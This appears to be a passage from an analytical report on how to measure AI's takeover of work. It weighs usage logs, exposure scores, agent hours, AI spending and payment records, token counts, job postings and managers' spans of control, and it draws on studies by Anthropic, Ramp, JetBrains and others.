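The 5% is a share of conversations with one company's model. It doesn't measure how much of the country's customer support AI handles, because complaints that people handle without AI don't appear in the log. The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to support. If programmers start sending 500,000 more requests a week, support drops from 5% to 3.3% of use, even though the model answers as many complaints as before. If the retailer switches to a competitor's model, its complaints disappear from the log, just as they would if people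 had taken the work back.

Conversations are also an awkward unit of work, because people may spread one task over several conversations or cover several tasks in one. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) adds that a prompt takes so little commitment that the same log entry could reflect idle curiosity or real reliance.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has used this method since early 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model, Claude. The September 2025 edition was the first to cover businesses that connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API). It classified 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in Claude's chat app.

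The 77% figure is partly a result of how the API is used, since a program that sends a request usually needs a finished answer and no person is there to work through the task with the AI. The figure doesn't show whether an employee used to do the work, or whether one checks the result before it takes effect. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Fortune (2025) that the report was not meant to draw conclusions about AI's future effect on the labor market, though he thought some effects were likely.

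The January 2026 edition found that AI had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in the first edition. Anthropic got the higher figure by combining data from successive editions. A task that has appeared once stays in the count, so the figure can rise even if use does not. A request for help with a task also doesn't show that the AI did it successfully. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory says Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it.

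In more recent work on agents, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week per user. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that when McCrory reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research in July 2026, he saw no significant effect on the US labor market. Unemployment in June was 4.2%. Treating the 77% as a forecast of national job losses within a year would have raised a false alarm.

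### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory turned the logs into a score for each occupation, which they call *observed exposure*. The New York Fed's study of job postings used these scores. As Anthropic explains, a task counts as covered only if an earlier study judged that a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time it takes, and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use then gets full weight and augmented use gets half:

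*occupation's score = sum over covered tasks of share of working time × (automated share of use + ½ × augmented share of use)*

The table applies this rule to customer service representatives, with invented numbers.

| Task | Share of working time | Covered? | Automated share of use | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about orders | 40% | Yes | 80% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
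| Resolving complaints | 30% | Yes | 40% | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Keeping records of calls | 20% | No, too rare in the logs | – | 0 | 0 |
| Inspecting returned goods | 10% | No, a language model can't speed it up | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 0.57 |

The score measures how many kinds of task AI has reached, not how much of each it has taken over, so a score of 0.57 does not mean that AI does 57% of customer support. Once complaints pass the threshold, they count as covered whether one retailer in fifty uses AI for them or all fifty do. In the accounts department, the score might have jumped in the first year and then stayed flat while AI's share of the work rose from 10% to 40%.

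Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks score 67%. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that 30% of workers have a score of zero, compared with 40% in the New York Fed's study. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but only 33% were covered. Some of the gap comes from law and habit. For example, a language model could help authorize prescription refills, but that task had not appeared in Claude's logs. Massenkoff and McCrory propose tracking how fast such gaps close as an early sign of change.

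Massenkoff and McCrory checked the scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. The bureau projects a 6% fall in employment for programmers, according to the technology news site TechInformed. This is weak support for the scores, because the bureau's forecasters have read the same news about AI as everyone else. Massenkoff and McCrory also point out that such projections have added little beyond extending past trends. They cite a well-known attempt to list jobs that companies could move abroad, which marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, though most of those jobs were still growing healthily ten years later.

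Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest exposure scores with unemployment among workers who score zero. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could detect a widening of the gap by about 1 percentage point. If 160 million people have jobs, the most exposed quarter is 40 million, so about 400,000 of them could become unemployed before the method clearly detected the rise.

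Unemployment is a poor measure of changes that happen through attrition, so Massenkoff and McCrory also measured the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. The rate stayed at about 2% in occupations with no exposure, but in the most exposed occupations it began to fall behind in 2024 and ended up about half a percentage point lower. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no such decline.

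The 14% figure is only just statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory looked at several outcomes and age groups, so a borderline result is more likely to have arisen by chance. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college, and surveys often misrecord job changes. The result is still useful because it comes from a household survey and agrees with the payroll records, which have different weaknesses.

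### Agent instructions on GitHub

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, so Lee, Cheon and Kim, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, looked for public evidence. People who use agents often write "skill files", short documents that describe a task and tell the agent how to do it. Many share these files on GitHub. Writing a skill file takes more commitment than typing a question, so Lee and colleagues treat it as a sign that someone has delegated the task.

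Lee and colleagues collected 3.8 million skill files from 282,200 public GitHub projects in July 2026. They removed files that were irretrievable, duplicated, non-English, unrelated to work or had very short descriptions, which left 887,568. They then used a language model to convert each skill's description, and each of about 18,000 O\*NET tasks, into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They scored each task by its average similarity to all the skills, then averaged the task scores within each occupation, weighted by importance.

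The resulting index runs from 0.041 for oral surgeons to 0.191 for computer programmers. Software testers, management analysts and technical writers also rank near the top, and roofers and bartenders near the bottom. The index rises with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but it falls with pay among those that need a master's degree or more, even after adjusting for what AI tools can do. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly educated professionals may do work that is hard to write down in advance, or that they can choose how much of it to write down.

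They also compared the index with a pre-ChatGPT ranking of jobs by risk of computerization. They split each list into high and low groups, and the overlap between the two high groups was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each group holds about half of the occupations, chance alone would produce 0.33, so the old ranking is almost no help in predicting where people now publish skills.

The index measures how closely texts resemble each other, not how much work agents do. A skill that nobody has run counts as much as one that runs a thousand times a day, and a programmer may write a skill for accountants that no accountant uses. Companies rarely publish the instructions for their own support agents, so the index may miss that work. Industrial production managers rank seventh, perhaps only because skill files often mention planning and coordination. The index also correlates only weakly with observed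 exposure (0.26, compared with 0.56 for a measure of what AI could be trained to do). Lee and colleagues infer that it currently reflects agents' potential to take over tasks more than their present use, which undercuts their case for treating it as a record of delegation.

The index's great advantage is that anyone can repeat it. A separate collection of skills gave similar results, and researchers could recalculate the index every month. Until someone does, nobody can test whether the number of skills for an occupation rises before hiring in it falls.

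### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Within a single firm, researchers can compare AI use with the number of employees and the amount of work they finish. Wilmers and colleagues did this for Anthropic in October 2026, using employment records, AI logs, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. From early 2025 to mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Outside the technical departments, they remained about a quarter of both hires and staff, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software, reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

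These shares fell while the company tripled in size in a year. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as saying that technical hiring kept growing, though technical staff slipped from 61% to 56% of all employees. Together, the shares imply that for every 1,000 employees at the start, the number of junior technical staff nearly doubled, from about 128 to about 235. If juniors had kept their old share of technical staff, there would have been about 353. Anthropic added junior jobs more slowly than it otherwise might have, but a count of its junior staff would have shown only growth.

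Promotions can also lower the junior share, and a famous, fast-growing company can attract experienced people whom other companies can't. The junior share held steady outside the technical departments, which makes a general preference for experience less likely, but competition for senior AI engineers could still explain part of the fall.

Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also tracked 192 engineers before and after they began using agents, and compared them with 74 who had not yet started. The adopters' output rose, and agents' code was no more likely than handwritten code to be deleted or reversed within 90 days. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so just as they started a project that needed a lot of code.

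People had trouble keeping up with the agents, which spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff outside the technical departments would need half their working week just to read what their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text by which AI companies meter use. At that rate, a person could read about 400,000 tokens in half of a 40-hour week.

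The share of Claude sessions that employees spent on "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This work includes writing instructions for agents, having them review one another and building tools to monitor them. The 22% comes from a program that classified 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it leaves out everything employees do without Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, incorrectly gives it as a share of employees' time. If the 2,000 summaries were spread evenly over ten months, sampling error alone would be about 6 percentage points either way in a single month, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

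Some work moved to AI without anyone leaving or any job going unfilled. One design team used to write short texts for Claude's website, such as greetings. It built a system that let agents write them, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Job postings and payroll totals would not show this kind of shift, and it would be hard to track with O\*NET's fixed list of tasks. It may be common, since people at the 58 companies that Anthropic interviewed often said that the most valuable uses of AI involved reorganizing roles.

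Anthropic has begun building an early-warning system that tracks which jobs AI is likely to disrupt, so that it can reassign people before their work disappears. A company can track this better than any outsider because it knows the total amount of work in each function. But the system protects people who already have jobs, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of Anthropic's measures directly address the slowdown in junior hiring.

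Agent hours gave Anthropic little warning of that slowdown, since they didn't exceed employees' hours until at least three months after it began. Postings for junior technical jobs dropped sharply from December 2025, and by January managers in core technical teams were discussing lower demand for juniors. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the crossover in hours to March, and the Guardian dates it to May. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* explains that the March figure includes agents that run without an employee directing them, which may account for the difference.

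### What the critics told the Guardian

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study reflects the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had checked it. Anthropic, which was then preparing to list on the stock market, possibly as early as November, did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. The company has published charts and totals but not the underlying data, so nobody else can reproduce the figures.

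Posada's criticism applies more strongly to agent hours than to the junior share of hires. The junior share is a fairly simple count, though it depends on which hires are classed as junior. Agent hours depend on a series of choices about what to include, and a large number would please investors who hope other companies will buy as many agents.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to give programming work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Baker was criticizing the policy and did not dispute the evidence that it exists. Morgan Frank, of Case Western Reserve University, said that in the wider labor market, conditions in occupations exposed to AI worsened before ChatGPT's launch. Frank suggested that companies may be reversing their pandemic hiring or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Job postings and payroll data support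 Frank on the timing, but neither explanation fits Anthropic, which was hiring quickly and had no pandemic hiring boom to reverse.

### What an agent hour measures

In August 2026, agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every employee hour across the company, and for 19 hours in the research departments alone. To calculate this, Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of agents that employees directed, including any helper agents those agents started, but left out waits longer than 30 minutes. They then divided the total by the number of employees times 40 hours a week.

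The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 points out in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) that three agents each running for an hour count as three hours. An engineer might start all three on the same fault and keep only the best repair. A company would not pay three people to do that, but an extra agent costs little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

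The six hours exclude only waits over 30 minutes, so they may include many shorter ones. If agents were waiting for 80% of the time counted, they were active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. Anthropic's employees may also work more than 40 hours a week. Agents also do some work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as a sales dashboard that one salesperson built in a few hours without knowing how to program. In Anthropic's (2025) survey of 132 engineers and researchers, respondents estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude.

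| Assumption | Agent hours per employee hour |
|---|---|
| As published | 6.0 |
| Employees work 50 hours a week | 4.8 |
| 27% of the agents' work is extra | 4.4 |
| Waiting makes up 80% of the hours counted | 1.2 |
| All three | 0.7 |

The last row is a pessimistic case, since most of the waiting may already be excluded. The published figure could also be too low, because it leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them.

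None of these adjustments accounts for how fast agents work. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed agents as they built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, and much of the rest was spent running tests and building the app. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. Agents can therefore do more work in fewer hours, so agent hours could fall even as AI takes over more work.

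Agent hours would be an almost useless measure of how much of the accounts department's work AI does. At the start, 40 employees and 10 agency workers, each working 160 hours a month, handled 20,000 invoices a month, or one every 24 minutes per worker. By the third year, AI did 40% of the work, the equivalent of 8,000 invoices. If the system takes ten seconds for each, it runs for about 22 hours a month, which is less than half a percent of the 4,800 hours that the 30 remaining employees work.

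Output per person gives a much better estimate. With the agency workers included, the department went from 400 invoices per person a month (20,000 divided by 50) to 667 (20,000 divided by 30). If nothing else changed, AI's share of the work is

*1 − old output per person ÷ new output per person*

which is 1 − 400 ÷ 667, or 40%. Better accounting software or simpler invoices would also raise output per person, so the usage log is still needed to confirm that AI was involved. Anthropic tracks invoices per person in its own accounts department, where output has risen. For its engineers, a 5.1-fold rise in commits would imply that AI does 80% of the work, but a commit can be a single corrected letter or a month's worth of code.

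## Does spending on AI show which work has left the payroll?

The company records the accounts department's monthly AI bill in the same ledger as wages and the temporary agency's invoices. If AI is taking over work that people used to do, spending should shift from wages or agency invoices to AI. The ledger also includes spending on the ten agency workers, who were never on the company's payroll.

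### One department's budget

The table shows the department's annual rate of spending at the end of each year, excluding overtime. It adds two smaller items to the earlier figures: a firm that scans paper invoices, and accounting software priced by the seat, or user. The cost of the AI system is *API spend*, because the company's own software sends invoices to the AI model and the supplier charges for each use.

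| Annual cost, in thousands of dollars | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' wages | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,450 | 2,100 |
| Agency workers | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanning firm | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Accounting software seats | 40 | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| API spend | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 3,400 | 3,500 | 2,798 | 2,544 |

In the first year the department costs 3% more than before, because the company pays for AI while still paying everyone who already worked there. AI spending, like recorded use, therefore gives about a year's warning before staff numbers fall. By the end of the third year, the company spends $1.2 million less on people and $400,000 more on AI, which is 33 cents more on AI for each dollar less on people.

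Few outsiders can see all the spending in the table. A firm that processes the company's card payments and invoices sees every line except wages. It would see spending on the agency and the scanning firm fall by $540,000 while API spending rose by $400,000, and might conclude that AI costs 74 cents for each dollar of work it replaces. A payroll processor would see wages fall, but not the change in spending on the agency, the scanning firm or AI.

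AI spending can also be hidden in the price of other software. If an accounting software company adds AI invoice matching and raises its price per seat, the customer's ledger shows only a more expensive subscription. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* warns that payment records miss AI features inside other software, free tools, and systems that companies build themselves.

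### From freelancers to AI

The manufacturer could easily cut the agency's contract, and freelancers are even easier to cut. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains that a company owes freelancers no severance pay and can let their contracts expire. Companies also usually hire them for well-defined tasks, such as designing a logo, that AI can do without knowing much about the company. Freelancers have no employer, so losing a client doesn't count as a layoff or separation in official statistics, and the client's payment records may be the only evidence of the loss.

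Ramp has such records because it provides company cards and pays invoices for businesses. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses them to follow thousands of Ramp's customers from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. All had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, grouped the firms by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, on the theory that firms that relied more on freelancers had more to gain from AI.

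By the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied most on freelancers had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to those that had relied least, and had raised the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points. Stevens reports that they spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on marketplaces. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, which fits better with the paper's statement that AI was 20 to 25 times cheaper. For the next most reliant group the figure was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the truth probably lies between the two groups' results. None of these figures includes spending on AI from Google, Meta or Microsoft, or the wages of engineers the firms hired to make AI work, so the full cost is higher.

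A bigger problem is how Stevens formed the groups. A firm that spent an unusually large share of its money on freelancers in the spring of 2022 may have been in the middle of a big project. Its share would then have dropped when the project ended, with or without AI. The most reliant firms had spent significantly more on marketplaces at the end of 2021 than in early 2022, so some of the decline came before ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges this but points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

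*What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026) gives newer figures from the same research. By the first quarter of 2026, 58.5% of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely, about eight points more than in the second quarter of 2025. That is hard to interpret without knowing how many would normally stop within four years. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.10%, while the share going to AI model providers rose from zero to almost 6%. That rise is over ten times the size of the fall, so most of the money these companies now spend on AI can't have come from freelancers' fees.

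Freelance marketplaces are also a small and unusual part of the labor market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that most work on them consists of short contracts with individuals, so they reveal little about how AI changes teams or whole firms.

### Outsourced work

Larger companies often outsource whole functions, and customer support is the best-known case. If a US bank ends its contract with a call center in Manila, the bank lays off nobody and its spending on outside services falls. Any layoffs happen at the call center and would appear in Philippine statistics. The bank's payment records would show the drop in spending but not whether AI caused it, because the bank may have moved the calls to a cheaper contractor. Some of the businesses that Anthropic interviewed had cut back on outsourcing.

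Employers can also delay job losses abroad by moving people to other work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online work in Kenya, describes a woman whose American employer found her another role as it automated its work. She was grateful, but resented the gap in pay and benefits that made workers like her attractive to the firm. Such a gap also gives the employer less reason to automate quickly, since AI has to cost less than a much lower wage.

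### Heavy spenders that hired more people

Ramp also publishes an AI Index, which measures the share of its customers that pay for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put that share at 46.6%, while official estimates had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. The Census Bureau had been asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods and services, and a manufacturer that used it only in the accounts department might reasonably have answered no. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports that the bureau's estimate rose to between 17% and 20% after it asked about use in any business function instead. Much of the remaining gap may be due to Ramp's customer base, which leans toward technology and office work.

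Whether a company pays for AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does there. TechInformed reports that 56% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in July 2026. The median adopter spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% was $7,401. Ramp announces in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that its index will now track spending per employee, explaining that the share of businesses using AI is rapidly approaching 100%. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 56% figure.

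Kharazian and colleagues found that the firms spending the most on AI grew, though they should have shrunk if that spending mainly replaced employees. The study combined Ramp's payment records with Revelio's staff counts for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. It counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in three consecutive months, and grouped adopters by their spending per employee in those months. The top third averaged $34 per employee a month and the rest about $3. Each group was compared with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later do so at a similar intensity.

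Over the two years after adoption, employment at the heavy spenders was 10.2% higher than expected from the comparison, and entry-level employment was 12% higher. Even their customer service staff grew by about 6%. The lighter spenders showed no detectable change. Heavy AI spending would therefore have been a false warning of falling headcount at many of these firms.

It is much less clear that AI caused the growth. The heavy spenders had only 27 employees on average, so 10% growth means fewer than three extra people. Those hires would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary, while AI at the initial rate would cost a typical firm about $11,000. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted, and a startup that has just raised money tends to hire and buy software at the same time. The heavy spenders' employment also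 differed from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, which suggests that employment at some of them was already following a different trend.

Ramp's two results can both be true of the same firm. It might stop paying six freelancers and hire one employee who does their work with AI. Revelio would record an extra employee, even though AI had taken over most of the freelancers' work.

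Ramp sells software that helps companies control their spending, so it benefits when they worry about their AI bills, and Revelio sells workforce data. Outsiders would need both companies' records to check the results. A simple bias toward one conclusion seems unlikely, since Ramp has published evidence both that AI replaces freelancers and that the companies buying the most AI hire more.

### Why the bill is a poor measure of the work

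An AI bill can rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose the accounts department has its AI system search five years of old invoices for duplicate payments, a job nobody had time for. If this costs $150,000, the bill rises from $400,000 to $550,000 while AI's share of the regular work stays at 40%. Waste can also raise the bill without changing that share, for example if the software sends an invoice's entire history to the model with every question.

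Some companies have rewarded spending for its own sake. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce and a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens. Amazon shut down a similar leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure. Another company ordered its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed, and they did, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold.

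Spending on AI can also fall while AI takes over more work. In the third year, the manufacturer pays about $4.17 for each of the 96,000 invoices a year that AI handles. If the price halves in the fourth year and AI's share rises from 40% to 50%, the company pays for 120,000 invoices at $2.08 each. API spend drops from $400,000 to $250,000, so someone who looked only at spending would think the company was using AI less.

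A company can get a price cut like this by changing models. Borri and colleagues report on a sample of requests that customers sent in the summer and fall of 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to hundreds of AI models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 69% of the tokens but only 25% of the spending. Closed models, which only their developers can distribute, accounted for 27% of the tokens and 74% of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much on average. At those prices, a company that switched from closed to open-weight models would cut its bill by 87% while using the same number of tokens.

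Counting tokens instead of dollars solves the price problem, but some tasks use far more tokens per request than others. Translation made up only 0.3% of the tokens in the OpenRouter sample, because a typical translation request used about 2,000 tokens, compared with 64,000 for a request to fix faulty code. Yet translation is one of the jobs that AI has affected most. Stevens cites research that found a 20% to 50% fall in demand for freelancers whose skills AI can replace, such as translators and writers. Role-play and fiction, meanwhile, used three times as many tokens as customer support.

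### Tokens and commits at JetBrains

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely token use follows output among software engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The company routes every call to a coding agent through one internal system that counts tokens. The researchers compared these counts with the number of commits each of 404 engineers made over five weeks in the summer of 2026. They mostly compared each engineer's weeks with one another, so that differences between engineers in role or habit would not distort the result.

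Engineers used only about 20% more tokens in weeks when they made twice as many commits as usual. When they used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. By the same estimate, ten times the usual tokens would go with only about 35% more commits.

In weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. A new AI model also arrived during the study, and in weeks when engineers relied on it, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. A forecaster who saw only the token count might have mistaken that increase for more work being done.

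Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two-fifths of the tokens were unrelated to the number of commits that week. Some of those tokens were probably wasted, but the engineers also used coding agents for data analysis, research and planning. In an anonymous survey, people in technical jobs reported some use other than coding in 89% of their evaluations of the agents. They also tended to report saving more time when the work would otherwise have involved more colleagues. Some of the tokens that produced no code may therefore have replaced a colleague's help, which is a change that someone studying absorption would want to detect.

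JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may have used some of the tokens to test its own products. Commits also vary in size and don't count design or review work. When the researchers allowed for errors in the commit count, the link between commits and token use became stronger, but twice as many commits still went with only about 40% more tokens. JetBrains set no spending targets, and the link is probably weaker at companies that do.

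The accounts department's bill is a better guide to how much work AI is doing than the engineering team's. The system does roughly the same thing to every invoice, so dividing API spend by the price per invoice gives a fair count of the invoices it handled. Engineers, by contrast, give agents open-ended tasks and choose how long to let them run. Spending can therefore track AI's share of the work in functions such as invoice checking, as long as the price and the software stay the same, but it is nearly useless for comparing an accounts department with an engineering team.

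### A simulated software team

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) uses a computer simulation to find the cheapest mix of developers and agents. The simulated team builds a product over two years. Developers and agents add features, introduce bugs and try to catch them before release, while developers also spend time supervising agents. Herbold created 432 scenarios with different developers, agents, project speeds and costs of bugs. For each scenario, a search program tried up to 20,000 teams and chose the one with the lowest total cost, including the damage from bugs that reached customers.

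AI's share of a budget can greatly understate its share of the work. In the cheapest teams, the median spending on agents was 32 cents for every dollar spent on developers. Yet where agents were capable, they built most of the new features, and developers spent nearly 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. Spending on agents was low because they cost much less per feature. A mid-level developer on $150,000 a year needs two hours to build a feature, which costs about $144, while the most capable agents use $7.60 worth of tokens.

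Spending on AI can also overstate how much work has left the payroll. In Herbold's pessimistic case, agents made as many mistakes as the weakest ones but cost ten times as much as the best. The teams that spent the most on agents relative to developers were in this group. They were cheaper than teams without AI in only 44% of scenarios, while teams with the most capable agents were cheaper in 99%. Herbold concludes that heavy token use may simply mean that agents are expensive for what they deliver. Even in ordinary cases, 61% of the spending on agents went to finding bugs, much of it to check code that other agents had written.

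These results depend on Herbold's assumptions, which come from benchmark scores, price lists and salary surveys, and nobody has compared the model with real projects. The finding about expensive agents is partly arithmetic, since a tenfold price increase raises spending even if the agents do no more work. But real budgets are ambiguous in the same way, because an outsider who sees a large AI bill usually doesn't know whether the agents are good.

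### Agent use, share prices and job postings

The November 2026 study by Borri and colleagues is the most ambitious attempt to connect AI consumption with hiring. It uses OpenRouter's records of about two quadrillion tokens from more than 400 models, roughly 2% of the world's AI consumption. To separate agents from chatbots, the researchers counted all the tokens in an exchange as agentic if the model ended its response by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. By this measure, agents' share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later, and the number of agentic tokens grew about 200-fold.

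OpenRouter's data don't identify which companies used the tokens, so Borri and colleagues used share prices instead. For each listed US company, they measured how its share price moved over 26 weeks when agentic token use grew faster or slower, after allowing for movements in the whole market. A company whose shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use jumps gets a high score, which they call its "agentic beta". The method relies on investors collectively knowing something about which companies agents will change. Companies with higher scores were somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months.

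The researchers then compared the scores with later job postings at 1,784 companies, using 34.8 million advertisements from Lightcast. In one test, they used every month of data. In another, they took the scores from just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released the much more capable Claude Code 2.0, and tracked postings from then on. The table shows how much lower the growth in postings was at a company whose score was one standard deviation higher. A company one standard deviation above average scores higher than roughly five-sixths of the others.

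| Test | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 0.9% (not significant) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| After the Claude Code release | 3.4% (borderline) | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| After the release, within the same occupation | 2.6% (not significant) | 3.3% | 3.2% |

From the start of 2024 until the release, job postings at high-scoring and low-scoring companies moved together. Afterward, high-scoring companies posted relatively fewer jobs every month until the comparison ended in June 2026. The gap was widest in January, at 7.6%. An estimate that also adjusts for a company's general exposure to AI implies that a company that normally posts 334 jobs a month would post about 82 fewer than its usual 2,006 over six months.

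The best evidence that agents contributed to the drop in postings is its timing and the lack of a clear link between postings and growth in other AI use. However, the scores measure how investors reacted, not whether a company used agents. If agents were taking over the work, postings should have fallen most in office jobs and in occupations highly exposed to AI. Instead, the estimated drop was about as large for factory and transport jobs (2.8%) as for sales and office jobs (2.7%), and no measure of occupational exposure made a consistent difference. Technology companies showed almost no effect. High-scoring companies may have been cutting costs throughout the business, perhaps because their managers expected agents to help later.

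Trade policy could also have affected the scores. The 26-week period before the release started at the end of March 2025, days before President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and share prices plunged. Agentic token use more than doubled in both April and May, then nearly halved in June. Companies whose shares recovered strongly that spring could have scored high because of tariffs rather than agents. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem, and the test on all months gives a similar but smaller result.

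Even if agents caused the whole effect, it would be of little use for forecasting what a single company will do. Six months after the release, the scores alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation in posting growth between companies. The result is also about job advertisements, which are an imperfect guide to hiring. The effect took about four months to become statistically clear, and Borri and colleagues published the result 14 months after the release.

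## Does a wider span of control mean that AI is doing managers' work?

*Span of control*, the number of people who report directly to one manager, might show changes in managers' own work, while job postings, payrolls and AI bills mostly show changes in the work they oversee. A manager answers questions, passes information up and down, assigns tasks and checks results, and AI can do part of each. A clerk can ask a chatbot instead of a supervisor how to record a refund, and software can draft the weekly report or flag an odd invoice. If this frees managers' time, a company can give each of them more people and leave some management posts empty.

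### How many people one manager can help

The standard model comes from Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the harder ones up to specialists. In the simplest version, each worker takes on one problem a day and solves a share *F* of them alone. Each remaining question takes up a share *h* of a manager's day. A manager with *n* workers therefore spends *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) of the day on questions, and has no time left when that equals 1:

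*span = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − F))*

Suppose workers solve 60% of problems themselves and each question takes a quarter of a day of the manager's time. Each worker then uses a tenth of the manager's time, so the manager can have 10 workers. If AI helps them solve 80% of problems, each worker uses a twentieth, and the span doubles to 20. AI can also change *h*, the time each question takes, for example by finding the relevant contract before the manager looks at the question.

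| What changes | Share workers solve (F) | Cost of a question (h) | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.25 | 10 |
| AI answers half of the workers' questions | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20 |
| AI halves the time a manager needs per question | 0.6 | 0.125 | 20 |
| AI answers the easy half, and the rest take twice as long | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |

In the last row, AI has taken over half of the questions and the span hasn't changed. A wider span can also be mistaken for a sign that AI is doing managers' work. Beginners ask the most questions, so a company that stops hiring them raises *F* and can widen its spans even if AI answers no questions.

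### Why spans might narrow first

Adding AI to the lower level of the hierarchy makes the forecast less clear. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extend Garicano's model with AI agents that can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do. They distinguish "basic" AI, which has the knowledge of a pre-AI worker, from "advanced" AI, which has the knowledge of a pre-AI manager.

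Basic AI makes routine work cheap, which raises demand for people who can handle exceptions. Some workers become managers, and the most knowledgeable managers switch from helping people to helping AI agents. Spans widen for some managers and narrow for others. Advanced AI instead answers the least knowledgeable workers' questions. The weakest managers return to routine work, and the remaining managers have wider spans. Only advanced AI therefore produces the pattern people usually expect of fewer managers and larger teams.

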